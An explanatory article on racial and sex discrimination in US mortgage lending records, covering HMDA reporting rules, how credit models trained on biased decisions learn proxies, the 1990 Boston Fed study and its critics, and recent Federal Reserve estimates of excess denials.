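# Discrimination in loan approval records and how credit models learn it

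## How a lending decision becomes training data

Credit models are statistical programs that estimate whether an applicant should get a loan or will repay it. They learn from lending records, which contain an applicant's details, the lender's decision and, if the lender made the loan, its repayment history. Some of these records include discriminatory decisions, in which loan officers refused women and members of racial and ethnic minorities whom they would otherwise have approved. The records do not distinguish these refusals from any others, so a model trained on them can repeat the pattern even if it is not given the applicant's race or sex.

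It is hard to tell how much lenders discriminate, because a lender can refuse one group more often while applying the same standards to everyone. Groups differ in income, savings and credit history. Nicholas Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, points out in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) that those differences may come from discrimination elsewhere, by employers or home appraisers. The difference in denial rates between two groups is called the denial gap. The part that remains after a researcher controls for recorded risk factors is the "unexplained" gap, which may reflect discrimination, risk factors missing from the record, or both.

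Much of the public evidence is American because of two statutes from the 1970s. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires lenders to report mortgage applications along with the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first banned discrimination based on sex or marital status, and Congress extended it in 1976 to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. People who share a trait covered by the ECOA form a protected group.

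### From the form to the file

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a mortgage. *Appendix B to Part 1003*, issued by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the bank to ask for her ethnicity, race and sex, but she may decline to answer. If she declines online, by mail or by phone, the bank reports the information as not provided. If she declines in person or on a video call, the loan officer must fill it in from her appearance or surname. Mortgage records therefore contain a mix of applicants' own answers, loan officers' guesses and blanks.

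The CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* lists the fields a lender must report. For income and credit score, the lender reports what it relied on, which need not be everything the applicant has. Suppose an applicant earns a salary of $64,000 and another $9,000 in commission, which she has received for eight months. If the bank's guidelines exclude commission received for less than a year, the record shows an income of 64 (in thousands of dollars), not 73. If officers quietly count the commission for some applicants and not for others, the favored applicants have higher recorded incomes, and a researcher who controls for income will miss this difference in treatment.

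The bank must also classify the outcome of each application, and the categories go beyond "approved" and "denied". It reports a denial if an applicant turns down its offer of a smaller loan, or if it approves her on condition of a larger down payment that she cannot make. If it asks in writing for another document and she misses the deadline, it can close the file as incomplete. If she tells the bank she is withdrawing before it makes a decision, the application counts as withdrawn. If a loan officer talks her out of applying, the data contains no record of her. Federal guidance gives requiring more paperwork from minority applicants as an example of illegal discrimination, but a bank that did this could end up recording more of their applications as "incomplete" or "withdrawn" without recording any more denials.

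The bank reports up to four principal reasons for a denial. It also reports the property's address and, in counties of more than 30,000 people, usually its census tract, a small statistical area. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Compliance Violations in 2024* lists the action taken and the census tract among the HMDA errors that examiners cited most often that year. In a model's training data, such errors would add noise to both the outcome it predicts and one of the inputs most likely to reveal an applicant's race.

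For 2026, the CFPB exempts banks with assets of $59 million or less from reporting mortgage data. For other banks, a CFPB rule (2015) added age, credit score and debt-to-income ratio to the data they report. It also added the results of automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether a mortgage qualifies and do not use race. The CFPB proposed to withhold credit scores and underwriting-system results from the published file, as Banking Exchange reported in *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice*. Outside researchers would then be able to control for fewer factors than regulators can.

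To turn the register into a training set, a modeler typically drops withdrawn and incomplete applications, codes approvals as 1 and denials as 0, and picks the columns the model may use. Each remaining application, including our applicant's, becomes one row.

### What a lender may ask, keep and use

A bank ordinarily cannot ask an applicant for a credit card or car loan about her race or sex. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), forbids it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* allows exceptions, chiefly for home loans, for self-tests in which a lender checks its own compliance, and for some small-business credit. The CFPB (2026) set January 1, 2028 as the compliance date for its rule on collecting small-business lending data. According to *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, a summary by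 the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that rule covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year and drops denial reasons from the data.

For most consumer credit, the file doesn't record the applicant's demographic group, so nobody can use it to directly compute the gap in denial rates between groups. The ban on asking about group membership protects applicants from officers who would misuse the answer, but it also makes it harder to detect officers who discriminate anyway based on a name or a face.

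Even a mortgage lender that holds information on applicants' protected traits can make little use of it when building a model. The lender may keep the data on file, but under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* it may use them to evaluate applications only as the rules on evaluation permit. Age is the only prohibited trait that a credit scoring system may include as a variable, according to the Federal Reserve's edition of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. A US lender's model is therefore normally group-blind, meaning that it does not use the protected trait as an input. A model that uses the trait is called group-aware.

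US law has two concepts of discrimination that bear on such a model. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. Under the commentary, this is illegal with or without conscious intent. One of its examples is a lender that relaxes its credit standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others and creditworthiness does not justify it. A high minimum loan amount could be such a rule if a protected group tends to buy cheaper homes and small loans are no riskier. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended them under ECOA from July 2026.

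Location does not fit neatly into either concept. An officer who turns down a house because of the neighbors' race commits disparate treatment, since the commentary counts the neighbors' race as a prohibited basis. A model that learned the officer's habit from old files is harder to classify. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, ECOA now covers neutral criteria only when they are proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected trait. The commentary also states that scoring systems generally treat all applicants "objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment. The formula is objective in that it gives two applicants with the same inputs the same score, but whether it is fair depends on what it learned to predict.

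### Decision labels and repayment labels

A decision label records whether a loan application was approved or denied, and a model trained on these labels learns to predict that decision. A lender may want such a model to automate its officers' decisions. Tenev mentions that a lender or regulator can also use a model of past decisions as a baseline and look for decisions that depart from it. A model trained only on HMDA data can predict decisions but not repayment, because the data contain no repayment history.

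A repayment label records whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. It measures what a lender cares about, and an officer's prejudice does not by itself make a borrower default. But the lender has this label only for loans it made. The legal definition of a statistically sound scoring system calls for data that compare "creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), but a lender never finds out which of the applicants it refused were creditworthy.

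The notation from here on follows Tenev's. For applicant $i$, let $X_i$ be the inputs available to the model, $g_i$ the applicant's group, and $y_i$ the recorded outcome, with 1 for approved and 0 for denied. Let $y_i^{\text{fair}}$ be the outcome that would have occurred without lender bias. A biased denial has $y_i = 0$ but $y_i^{\text{fair}} = 1$. Nobody observes $y^{\text{fair}}$, so the model learns from $y$. With enough data, it learns $E(y \mid X)$, the share of past applicants with the same inputs whom the lender approved.

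Leaving $g$ out of the inputs does not take it out of $y$. The share that a group-blind model learns is an average over the groups:

$$E(y \mid X) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid X)\, E(y \mid X, g)$$

If loan officers treated one group worse, the approval rate for applicants with the same inputs, $E(y \mid X, g)$, is lower for that group. If an input such as location helps predict who belongs to the group, the probability of membership, $P(g \mid X)$, changes with that input, and the predicted approval rate falls where the group is more common. A permitted input that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy.

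### Two districts

In a hypothetical town, groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 are creditworthy. Loan officers refuse everyone who is not creditworthy, but they also unfairly refuse a quarter of the creditworthy applicants in group B. The town has two districts, and District 1 is home to 90% of group B and 10% of group A. Within each group, creditworthy applicants are as likely to live in District 1 as applicants who are not creditworthy.

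The bank trains a group-blind model on these decisions, with creditworthiness and district as inputs. For applicants who are not creditworthy it learns an approval rate of zero. For the creditworthy it learns this:

| Creditworthy applicants | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved / applied | 80 / 80 | 720 / 720 |
| Group B, approved / applied | 540 / 720 | 60 / 80 |
| Both groups, approved / applied | 620 / 800 | 780 / 800 |
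| Approval rate the model learns | 77.5% | 97.5% |

District is unrelated to creditworthiness here, and the officers ignored it. The 20-point difference comes entirely from who lives in each district.

The bank turns a predicted rate into a decision with a cutoff. Suppose it approves only applicants whose predicted rate is at least 80%. It then denies every creditworthy applicant in district 1, including 720 of the 800 creditworthy B applicants (90%) and 80 of the 800 creditworthy A applicants (10%). The loan officers had denied 25% of creditworthy B applicants and no creditworthy A applicants. Among all applicants, creditworthy or not, the gap in denial rates grows from 20 percentage points in the record (40% for B, 20% for A) to 64 under the model (92% for B, 28% for A).

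With a cutoff of 50%, both districts pass. The bank approves every creditworthy applicant from both groups, every decision equals $y^{\text{fair}}$, and the denial gap is zero. The same model, trained on the same biased record, can therefore amplify the officers' bias or erase it, depending on the cutoff.

A bank that chose its cutoff to match past decisions as often as possible would choose 50%, the harmless one. At that cutoff the model matches the officers' decisions in 1,800 of 2,000 cases, compared with 1,360 at 80%. A cautious bank might instead automate approval only where officers nearly always approved, and refuse everyone else. A bank that wanted to keep lending to the same number of people, 1,400, would approve all 800 creditworthy applicants in district 2 and have room for 600 of the 800 in district 1. If it chose those 600 at random, it would refuse on average 22.5% of the creditworthy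 B applicants and 2.5% of the creditworthy A applicants, close to the officers' own refusal rates.

The 50% cutoff does not always work either. It works here because the officers approved most of the creditworthy B applicants. If they had refused 60% of them, the learned rate in district 1 would be 46%, and the cutoff would reject every applicant from the district.

Dropping the district from the inputs removes the problem in this example. The model then learns one approval rate, 87.5%, for all creditworthy applicants, and they pass both cutoffs. The problem is harder to remove in real files, because many columns contain some information about both group and risk. Tenev notes that a model may fail to copy a bias if it is not flexible enough, or if the groups' recorded inputs are too similar for it to tell them apart. He tested this by adding a known bias to real mortgage records.

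Suppose the officers instead refuse a quarter of creditworthy applicants from district 1, whatever their group, because they dislike the people who live there. They turn away 180 creditworthy applicants from group B and 20 from group A, so B still bears 90% of these refusals. But a researcher who compares A and B applicants within the same district finds no difference, meaning that $E(y \mid X, g)$ no longer depends on $g$. Tenev therefore separates this case from open use of group membership. A correction based on the effect of group, with the other inputs held fixed, will have nothing to correct.

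### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A model trained on repayment no longer imitates the officers, but their decisions still determine which repayments it can learn from. The lender never observes repayment for applicants it refused, which is called the problem of selective labels. In the two-district town, the officers made 1,400 loans, and if creditworthy means that the borrower repays, all 1,400 were repaid. Of the 600 applicants they refused, 400 would have defaulted and 200, all from group B, would have repaid.

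Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes by reject inference, which means guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid. One crude method counts them all as defaulters. In the example, this records the 200 creditworthy B applicants as defaulters, 180 of them in district 1. The repayment column is then identical to the decision column, and the model learns 77.5% and 97.5% again. Another method fits a model to the loans the bank made and uses it to score the people the bank refused. In the example, none of those loans defaulted, so the model predicts that everyone repays, including the 400 who would not. This method assumes that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded details, which is false if loan officers are good at telling which of them will repay. A lender can also get real outcomes for some of them by checking how they fared on loans from other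 lenders, or by approving a few at random and accepting the losses.

Selective labels can sometimes favor the group that officers treated badly. Suppose officers hold group B to a stricter standard, using interview impressions that they never write down. The B applicants they approve are then safer than their records suggest, and default less often than A borrowers with the same recorded details. A repayment model may therefore rate district 1 as a good risk, turning the officers' bias against group B into a bias in its favor. But group B has fewer loans in the file, so any estimate about its members is less reliable.

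The gap in the data can also perpetuate itself. If the bank adopts the model with the 80% cutoff, its next batch of loans will go to 720 A borrowers and 80 B borrowers, all in district 2. A later repayment model would be trained without any loans from district 1, so it could not learn that the district's 800 creditworthy residents would have repaid. Tenev avoids this problem by modeling approvals, but the model then predicts the officers' judgment rather than repayment.

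### Inputs that tell less about one group

A model can treat groups unequally even when every label is correct. Suppose the two groups still have 1,000 applicants each, with 800 creditworthy in each group, but no loan officers are biased. Credit files perfectly separate good risks from bad ones in group A but are blank in group B, so the best available prediction for every group B applicant is an 80% chance of repayment. The bank makes the right decision for everyone in group A whether it sets the approval cutoff at 85% or 75%. In group B, it refuses everyone at the 85% cutoff, including 800 people who would have repaid, and approves everyone at the 75% cutoff, including 200 who will default.

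The predictions in this example are calibrated because the predicted default rate in each group matches the actual rate. Calibration is a useful check, but a calibrated model may still fail to distinguish higher-risk applicants from lower-risk ones.

Real credit files can contain little information, though they are rarely blank. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how past discrimination and under-representation in lending data may leave some applicants with noisier or incomplete credit histories, and so make predictions about them less certain. Groups with such histories may see both more refusals of people who would have repaid and more loans to people who then default.

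The same input can also predict lending decisions differently for different groups. In the 2018 mortgage data that Tenev uses, lenders denied Hispanic or Latino applicants more often than others overall, but among applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, they denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of the rest. A group-blind model fitted to everyone will mostly follow the majority's pattern and may predict denial for minority applicants whom loan officers would have approved. Tenev suggests that such a difference could also arise with the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, if minority applicants who borrow a large share of the price tend to have steadier jobs that make up for it. A loan officer normally sees an applicant's employment history, but HMDA data don't include it.

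## Boston, 1990: the study that added credit histories to mortgage records

The first mortgage records to show applicants' race held even less information about risk than today's. Before 1989, HMDA required lenders to report only where they made loans. Amendments that year also required them to report each applicant's race, sex and income, along with the lender's decision. The first such data, for 1990, came out in October 1991. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) report that lenders had denied black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Boston lenders turned down high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones.

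Some people took the gap as evidence of discrimination. Lenders answered that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, as the Boston Fed (2020) recalls in a retrospective. Either side could have been right. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the lender denies applicant $i$, $g_i$ be 1 if the applicant is black or Hispanic, and $Z_i$ be 1 if the applicant has a bad credit history:

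$$d_i = \alpha + \gamma g_i + \beta Z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

A researcher who has no data on $Z$ and simply compares the two groups' denial rates will measure, on average,

$$\gamma + \beta(\bar Z_1 - \bar Z_0)$$

where $\bar Z_1$ and $\bar Z_0$ are the shares of minority and white applicants with bad credit. Suppose bad credit raises the chance of denial by 40 percentage points, and 50% of minority applicants have it, compared with 20% of white applicants. The denial gap is then 12 points even if lenders ignore race entirely ($\gamma = 0$). Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

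Income was the only financial fact about applicants in the 1990 data, and it revealed little about the strength of an application, because people with lower incomes usually buy cheaper homes. Lenders denied 9.9% of applicants whose debt payments would take up to 36% of their income, and 38.8% of those whose payments would take more than 40%. A model that Munnell and colleagues fitted using only race, sex, income and loan amount predicted denial rates of 14.0% and 16.2% for these two groups. Its predictions barely separated strong applications from weak ones, so they could not be used to check whether minority applicants had weaker ones.

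### Thirty-eight more columns

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (the Boston Fed), a regional branch of the US central bank, asked 131 lenders to add 38 items to the mortgage records they had already filed. Each lender had received at least 25 mortgage applications in 1990. The items included assets, debts, late payments, bankruptcies, years in the job and the appraised value of the home. Most came from the standard application form, and others came from credit reports and lenders' worksheets.

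The request covered every black and Hispanic applicant at these lenders and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. The researchers chose not to match each minority applicant with a similar white one, because matching would have required them to decide in advance which characteristics cause denials. The few lenders that kept track reported spending about an hour and $30 per loan.

The researchers never saw the loan files. Browne and Tootell (1995), who helped write the study, explain that the Boston Fed had no right to see them because it was not the lenders' primary regulator. The Boston Fed screened the lenders' answers for odd values and asked the lenders to check those against the files. Some lenders also corrected their original reports. One suburban bank found that 51 applicants it had reported as Hispanic were white.

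The final sample had 3,062 applications for conventional home-purchase loans, 2,340 from white applicants and 722 from black or Hispanic applicants, whom the researchers combined into one group. Lenders denied 10.3% of the white applicants and 28.1% of the minority applicants. The researchers left out withdrawn applications, which can hide refusals, but these made up about 8% of applications in each group.

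The added data gave some support to lenders' argument that minority applicants were, on average, riskier to lend to. Among approved applicants, the median loan was 85% of the home's appraised value for minority borrowers and 77% for white borrowers. About 23% of approved minority applicants had poor credit histories, compared with 15% of approved white applicants. Minority applicants were also much more likely to be buying a two- to four-family house, where the lender has to judge future rental income as well as the buyer's finances.

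### The gap after controls

Munnell and colleagues used a logit regression, which models the log of the odds of denial as a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta' X_i + \gamma g_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of denial and $X_i$ holds the financial, employment and neighborhood variables. The estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.68, with a t-statistic of 5.0 (anything above 2 is conventionally significant). Since $e^{0.68}$ is about 2, a minority applicant faced roughly twice the odds of denial of a white applicant with the same recorded characteristics. The authors also converted some of the coefficients into relative increases in the average probability of denial:

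| Characteristic | Coefficient | Increase in probability of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Public record of default, such as a bankruptcy | 1.20 | 114% |
| Black or Hispanic | 0.68 | 56% |
| Buying a two- to four-family home | 0.58 | 42% |
| Self-employed | 0.52 | 35% |

As a check, the researchers fitted a model to white applicants only and used it to predict denials for minority applicants. It predicted that lenders would deny 20.2% of minority applicants if they treated them like white applicants with the same characteristics. Lenders actually denied 28.1%. The recorded characteristics therefore account for 9.9 points of the original 17.8-point gap and leave 7.9 points unexplained. The study's headline figure, that minority applicants were "roughly 60 percent more likely" to be turned down, comes from rounding the 56% in the table. This corresponds to a denial rate of about 17% for minority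 applicants with white applicants' characteristics, against 11% for white applicants.

Lenders approved about 97% of minority applicants with unblemished credentials. But fewer than 20% of borrowers had no blemish, and loan officers had a lot of discretion over the rest. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, suggested that debt payments should take at most 36% of income, but they accepted more if the lender documented "compensating factors" such as large savings. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders were more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants.

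The bias is hard to find by reading loan files one at a time, because almost every denied applicant had some flaw that could justify the denial. Denied minority applicants also typically had weaker finances than denied white applicants. The bias appears only across hundreds of decisions, and credit models also learn from decisions at that scale.

### Were the data any good?

The study was influential and drew a lot of criticism. Browne and Tootell answered the critics in detail, though they were defending their own work. Their rebuttals use a slightly different base model, in which the race coefficient is 0.62.

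David Horne, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had notes from examiners who had reviewed about 100 of the loan files. According to Browne and Tootell, all of these files were for applicants who were denied even though the Boston model put their chance of denial below 50%. Examiners reviewing such a lopsided sample could find a good reason for a denial that the data missed, but not a flaw that a lender overlooked when approving a white applicant.

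Many of Horne's corrections changed figures by a few dollars. Others changed definitions, such as counting rejected counteroffers as approvals instead of denials. When Browne and Tootell reran the model on his corrected data, the race coefficient fell only to 0.55.

Horne also argued that the result depended largely on two lenders that actively served minority borrowers. Without them, the coefficient drops to 0.44. This is still statistically significant, as Browne and Tootell stress, but two lenders out of 131 evidently account for a good part of the estimate.

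The economists Day and Liebowitz inferred interest rates from applicants' housing costs and found about 90 that looked impossible. Browne and Tootell replied that nearly all the rates that looked too low were for two- to four-family houses, where expected rent reduces the recorded cost. In a separate article, Liebowitz reported that the race effect among one group of single-family buyers disappeared when he removed six applications, almost half of the group's 14 minority denials.

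Glennon and Stengel (1994), economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, carried out a more independent check. In *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*, they agreed with the critics that the data contained many errors. They corrected the more obvious ones and tried other model specifications, but still found a large race effect, with about half of the denial gap remaining after controls. They called this a "qualified confirmation" because the public data did not let them test every objection.

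Browne and Tootell overstate their case when they argue that random errors in the control variables would not normally bias the race coefficient. If minority applicants have worse credit histories on average, and the file records those histories with some error, controlling for them removes only part of their effect. The rest ends up in the race coefficient. Small errors can't plausibly produce an effect this large, but they probably increase it somewhat.

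### Missing variables, and one that may not belong

The survey asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines. Lenders answered yes for 90.6% of white applicants and 74.5% of minority applicants. Munnell and colleagues left this answer out of their model. Critics added it, and Browne and Tootell found that adding it lowers the race coefficient from 0.62 to 0.47.

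Whether to include the answer about credit guidelines depends on what it means. If lenders were reporting something real about credit that the other columns missed, leaving it out overstates discrimination. But lenders filled in the survey after the decision, knowing whether they had denied the applicant. Browne and Tootell point out that some denied applicants with almost no recorded credit problems were recorded as failing the guidelines. The answers also varied with the size of the loan relative to the home's value, which is not part of a credit history. Many lenders seem to have been, in effect, reporting the decision a second time, and controlling for that would hide discrimination. Even with the answer included, a coefficient of 0.47 means 60% higher odds of denial.

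Yezer, Phillips and Trost also objected that lending is a negotiation before the decision, and that an applicant who expects a denial can offer a larger down payment. The size of the loan would then depend partly on the lender's attitude, and treating it as a fixed input could distort the race coefficient. Browne and Tootell doubted that many buyers had enough cash to negotiate this way, since median liquid assets were $1,036 among Americans who had owned their homes for less than two years. They also replaced the loan-to-value ratio with a prediction based partly on income and potential work experience, and the race coefficient rose to 0.82. That test is weak evidence, because the coefficient on the predicted ratio was negative and far from significant. It is more convincing that the race coefficient stayed between 0.62 and 0.70 when the effect of the loan-to-value ratio was set well above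 or below its estimate.

Negotiation could also hide discrimination. If loan officers coach white applicants to pay off a debt or explain a late payment, those applicants end up with better files, and the model attributes their approvals to the files rather than the coaching. The study measured only how lenders treated final applications.

Mark Zandi, an economist, thought the study had neglected Boston's collapsing economy. In an exchange with Browne in American Banker, he said that cheaper homes had lost nearly 20% of their value in 1990 in the county where 60% of the minority applicants lived. Browne and Tootell say that cheaper homes in the area lost less of their value than expensive ones that year. The dispute may not matter much, because Munnell and colleagues also ran a version with a separate control for each of more than 500 census tracts, which accounts for most differences between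 neighborhoods, and the race coefficient went up.

The authors also added a control for each lender, in case minority applicants had happened to choose stricter ones, and the basic result held. They found a race effect at both large and small lenders.

### Why average default rates mislead

The most persistent objection concerned default rates rather than control variables. Critics argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority applicants they approved should default less. Yinger (1996) notes that black borrowers had higher default rates than white borrowers on average, and that several columnists concluded from this that lenders did not discriminate.

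The original evidence for Boston was poor. The journalists Brimelow and Spencer relied on a table in the study that showed similar foreclosure rates in white and minority neighborhoods. Those figures included landlords' properties and did not give the owner's race. Also, more than half of the minority applicants in the sample planned to buy in mostly white areas.

Better data would not have rescued the test. Browne and Tootell give a hypothetical example in which a lender approves white applicants with up to a 5% chance of default, but minority applicants only up to 4%. The groups contain different mixes of risk:

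| Average chance of default | White applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 5 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 15 |
| 2.5% | 15 | 30 |
| 3.5% | 15 | 20 |
| 4.5% | 15 | 15 (all denied) |
| Over 5% | 10 (all denied) | 15 (all denied) |

The lender approves 90 of the 100 white applicants, and on average 2.3% of those approved default. It approves 70 of the 100 minority applicants, and 2.4% of those approved default. The lender openly discriminates against the 15 minority applicants in the 4.5% row, yet its minority borrowers default slightly more often than its white borrowers. If minority applicants had the same mix of risk as white applicants, the minority default rate would be 1.8% and the test would detect the discrimination.

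The average default rate fails as a test for discrimination because most approved borrowers are well inside the cutoff, and their default rate depends on who applies. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Discrimination is visible among the borrowers at the cutoff. In the example, the riskiest approved white borrowers have a 4.5% chance of default, and the riskiest approved minority borrowers have a 3.5% chance. Comparing the profit from these marginal loans would test for discrimination, but it requires repayment data, which the Boston study did not have.

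The mix of risk did differ in Boston. Tootell (1993) ranked the study's applicants by estimated creditworthiness and found minority applicants much more concentrated at the weak end. He also showed that controlling for creditworthiness is not enough. Even if white and minority borrowers with the same recorded risk default equally often, we learn nothing from this about the minority applicants in the 4.5% row, who never got a loan. This is the selective labels problem again, and it affects the applicants who matter most in a test for discrimination.

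Comparing default rates between groups proves little about whether lenders discriminate. A group with more applicants near the cutoff will default more often even if the lender applies one standard to everybody, so a higher minority default rate is not evidence that lenders favor minorities. Equal default rates do not rule out discrimination either, because officers who dislike some applicants may deny safe and risky ones alike, which need not change the average default rate of those they approve.

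### What survived

In *Evidence on Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Ladd (1998) traced much of the argument to confusion over what discrimination means. The default-rate test is meant to detect lenders who give up profit to discriminate, but the law forbids disparate treatment whether or not it is profitable. Ladd concluded that studies of loan denials like the Boston study are an appropriate test under the legal definition, and that the Boston results made it "quite clear that lenders discriminate."

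A year later the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published *What We Know About Mortgage Lending Discrimination in America*, whose authors included the economists Stephen Ross and John Yinger. The report described a reanalysis of the Boston data that still found large differences in denial rates, which the critics' objections to the data and statistical methods could not explain. It argued that the burden of proof had shifted to those who denied that lenders discriminated.

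That seems right about the existence of a race effect in this sample, but the size of the effect is less certain. The coefficient ranges from 0.44 without the two lenders to about 0.7 in the original model, which corresponds to odds of denial about 1.6 to 2 times as high. The lower estimates are more plausible if the guidelines answer holds real information about credit. These results cover one metropolitan area in 1990, so they don't show how much lenders discriminate elsewhere or now.

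### A training file with the answer column included

The Boston Fed released the data to researchers in 1993. To protect applicants and lenders, it removed a few variables, including the lender's identity, the census tract and details of the applicant's occupation. Stock and Watson's econometrics textbook and the R package AER both later included a version, called HMDA, for teaching students to predict loan denials.

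The public file records lenders' decisions but not whether borrowers repaid, so a model trained on it learns to predict those decisions. Glennon and Stengel fitted the original model to 2,932 applications in the file and got a race coefficient of 0.71. If the model gives a white applicant a 10% chance of denial, changing only the race column raises it to 18%. For an applicant at 40%, the same change raises it to 58%. A lender that used this model and denied everyone above 50% would approve the first applicant in either case, but would deny the second if the race column were changed.

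A US lender could not use the race column, so a more realistic exercise is to refit the model without it. A logit model with an intercept always predicts the right total number of denials in its training data. Because the race coefficient is positive when race is included, a model without race must predict too few denials for minority applicants and, by the same number, too many for white applicants. Its average predicted denial rate for minority applicants would probably fall between the 20.2% predicted by the model fitted only to white applicants and the actual rate of 28.1%.

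A model trained without the race column would therefore still learn some of the officers' bias, probably through columns on which the groups differ, such as whether the applicant was buying a two- to four-family home. The model would tend to give that column more weight than lenders did, which would also hurt white buyers of such homes. Including the guidelines answer would be a worse mistake. It would make the predictions look much better, but a lender scoring a new applicant would not have it, at least not in the form that the survey recorded after the decision.

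Accuracy scores reveal little of this. With a 50% cutoff for the predicted chance of denial, the Boston model is right about 89% of the time, but Glennon and Stengel point out that a rule that approves everyone is right 85.5% of the time. The model identifies about 98% of approvals and only 35% of denials. A lender using that cutoff would approve most of the applicants its officers had denied, whatever their race. To deny as many people as the officers did, the lender would have to lower the cutoff, and the race effect would then decide the outcome for a different set of applicants.

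## US mortgage applications since 2018: how much of the denial gap is discrimination

For its study of 1990 applications, the Boston Fed had to ask lenders for credit histories. Since 2018, HMDA has required most lenders to report credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios, so economists with access to the confidential file can estimate how much of the denial gap is discrimination across the whole country. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), who all work in the Federal Reserve System, conclude that unequal treatment by lenders now explains much less of the gap than earlier research suggested. Their 2024 working paper with the same title gives the detailed analysis.

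### A benchmark without race

The researchers started with nearly 15 million applications from 2018 and 2019 to buy or refinance a home the owner would live in. They left out withdrawn and incomplete applications, loans other than 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, and "jumbo" loans too large for government programs. They kept only applications that went through one of three automated underwriting systems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run two of these. The third belongs to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to borrowers with small down payments or low credit scores. About 9 million applications remained.

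These systems are not allowed to use the applicant's race or neighborhood, but they do use facts that HMDA leaves out, such as cash reserves and late payments. The lender does not have to follow their recommendations. An underwriter, usually not the loan officer who dealt with the applicant, makes the final decision. The underwriter can apply stricter standards than the system's, known as overlays, or approve an applicant whom the system turned down but who has a good explanation for an old debt.

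Let $A_i$ be 1 if the system recommends denying applicant $i$, and $d_i$ be 1 if lender $j$ denies the application:

$$A_i = a(X_i, u_i) \qquad\qquad d_i = h_j(X_i^*, u_i, w_i, g_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ contains the risk factors that HMDA records, and $u_i$ contains those available only to the system and the lender. $X_i^*$ is $X_i$ after the lender has verified it, $w_i$ is anything else the lender considers, and $\varepsilon_i$ is human error. Disparate treatment means that $h_j$ depends on the applicant's group, $g_i$. The system's rule, $a$, does not use $g_i$. If the system recommends denial more often for black applicants than for white applicants with the same $X$, the difference must come from $u$. A gap in lenders' own decisions is harder to interpret because it can come from $g$, $u$, $w$ or the verification.

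### From nine points to two

Lenders denied 18% of black applicants, 11% of Hispanic applicants, 10% of Asian applicants and 8% of white applicants. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants. They also wanted to borrow more relative to the home's value, 91% on average compared with 83% for white applicants. The automated systems recommended denying 14% of black applicants and 5% of white applicants, so the gap between the two groups would have been about 9 points even if lenders had followed every recommendation.

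Controlling for the system's recommendation cuts the black-white gap in lenders' denial rates from 9.1 percentage points to 4.3. Adding the recorded risk factors, the county and month, and the lender cuts it to 2.0. The Hispanic-white gap falls from 2.9 points to 0.9, while the Asian-white gap rises slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4. Bhutta and colleagues call the remaining gaps "excess denials."

They also ran the analysis on a larger sample that includes applications without a system recommendation. Adding the controls in stages gives these gaps relative to white applicants, in percentage points:

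| Controls (each row adds to the one above) | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Census tract | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The credit score removes 3.4 points of the black-white gap, more than any other control, though its share would change if the controls were added in a different order. The Asian-white gap grows at first because Asian applicants have higher incomes on average, which should have led to fewer denials. The last row compares applicants within the same census tract, which would hide any refusals that lenders based on neighborhood. This comparison lowers the black-white gap by only 0.4 points, so such refusals can't account for much of the gap.

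In the main sample, 2.0 points works out to about 13,500 denials among 676,000 black applicants over two years.

The Boston study left a gap of 7.9 percentage points unexplained. The Boston researchers also had detailed controls, so Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall since then to better compliance with fair-lending law. The fall is smaller when the gap is measured against the average denial rate, because lenders now deny a much smaller share of applicants. In Boston, the unexplained gap was about 54% of the average denial rate. For conventional purchase loans in the new data, the closest match, it is 1.5 points, or about 29% of the average denial rate of 5.1%.

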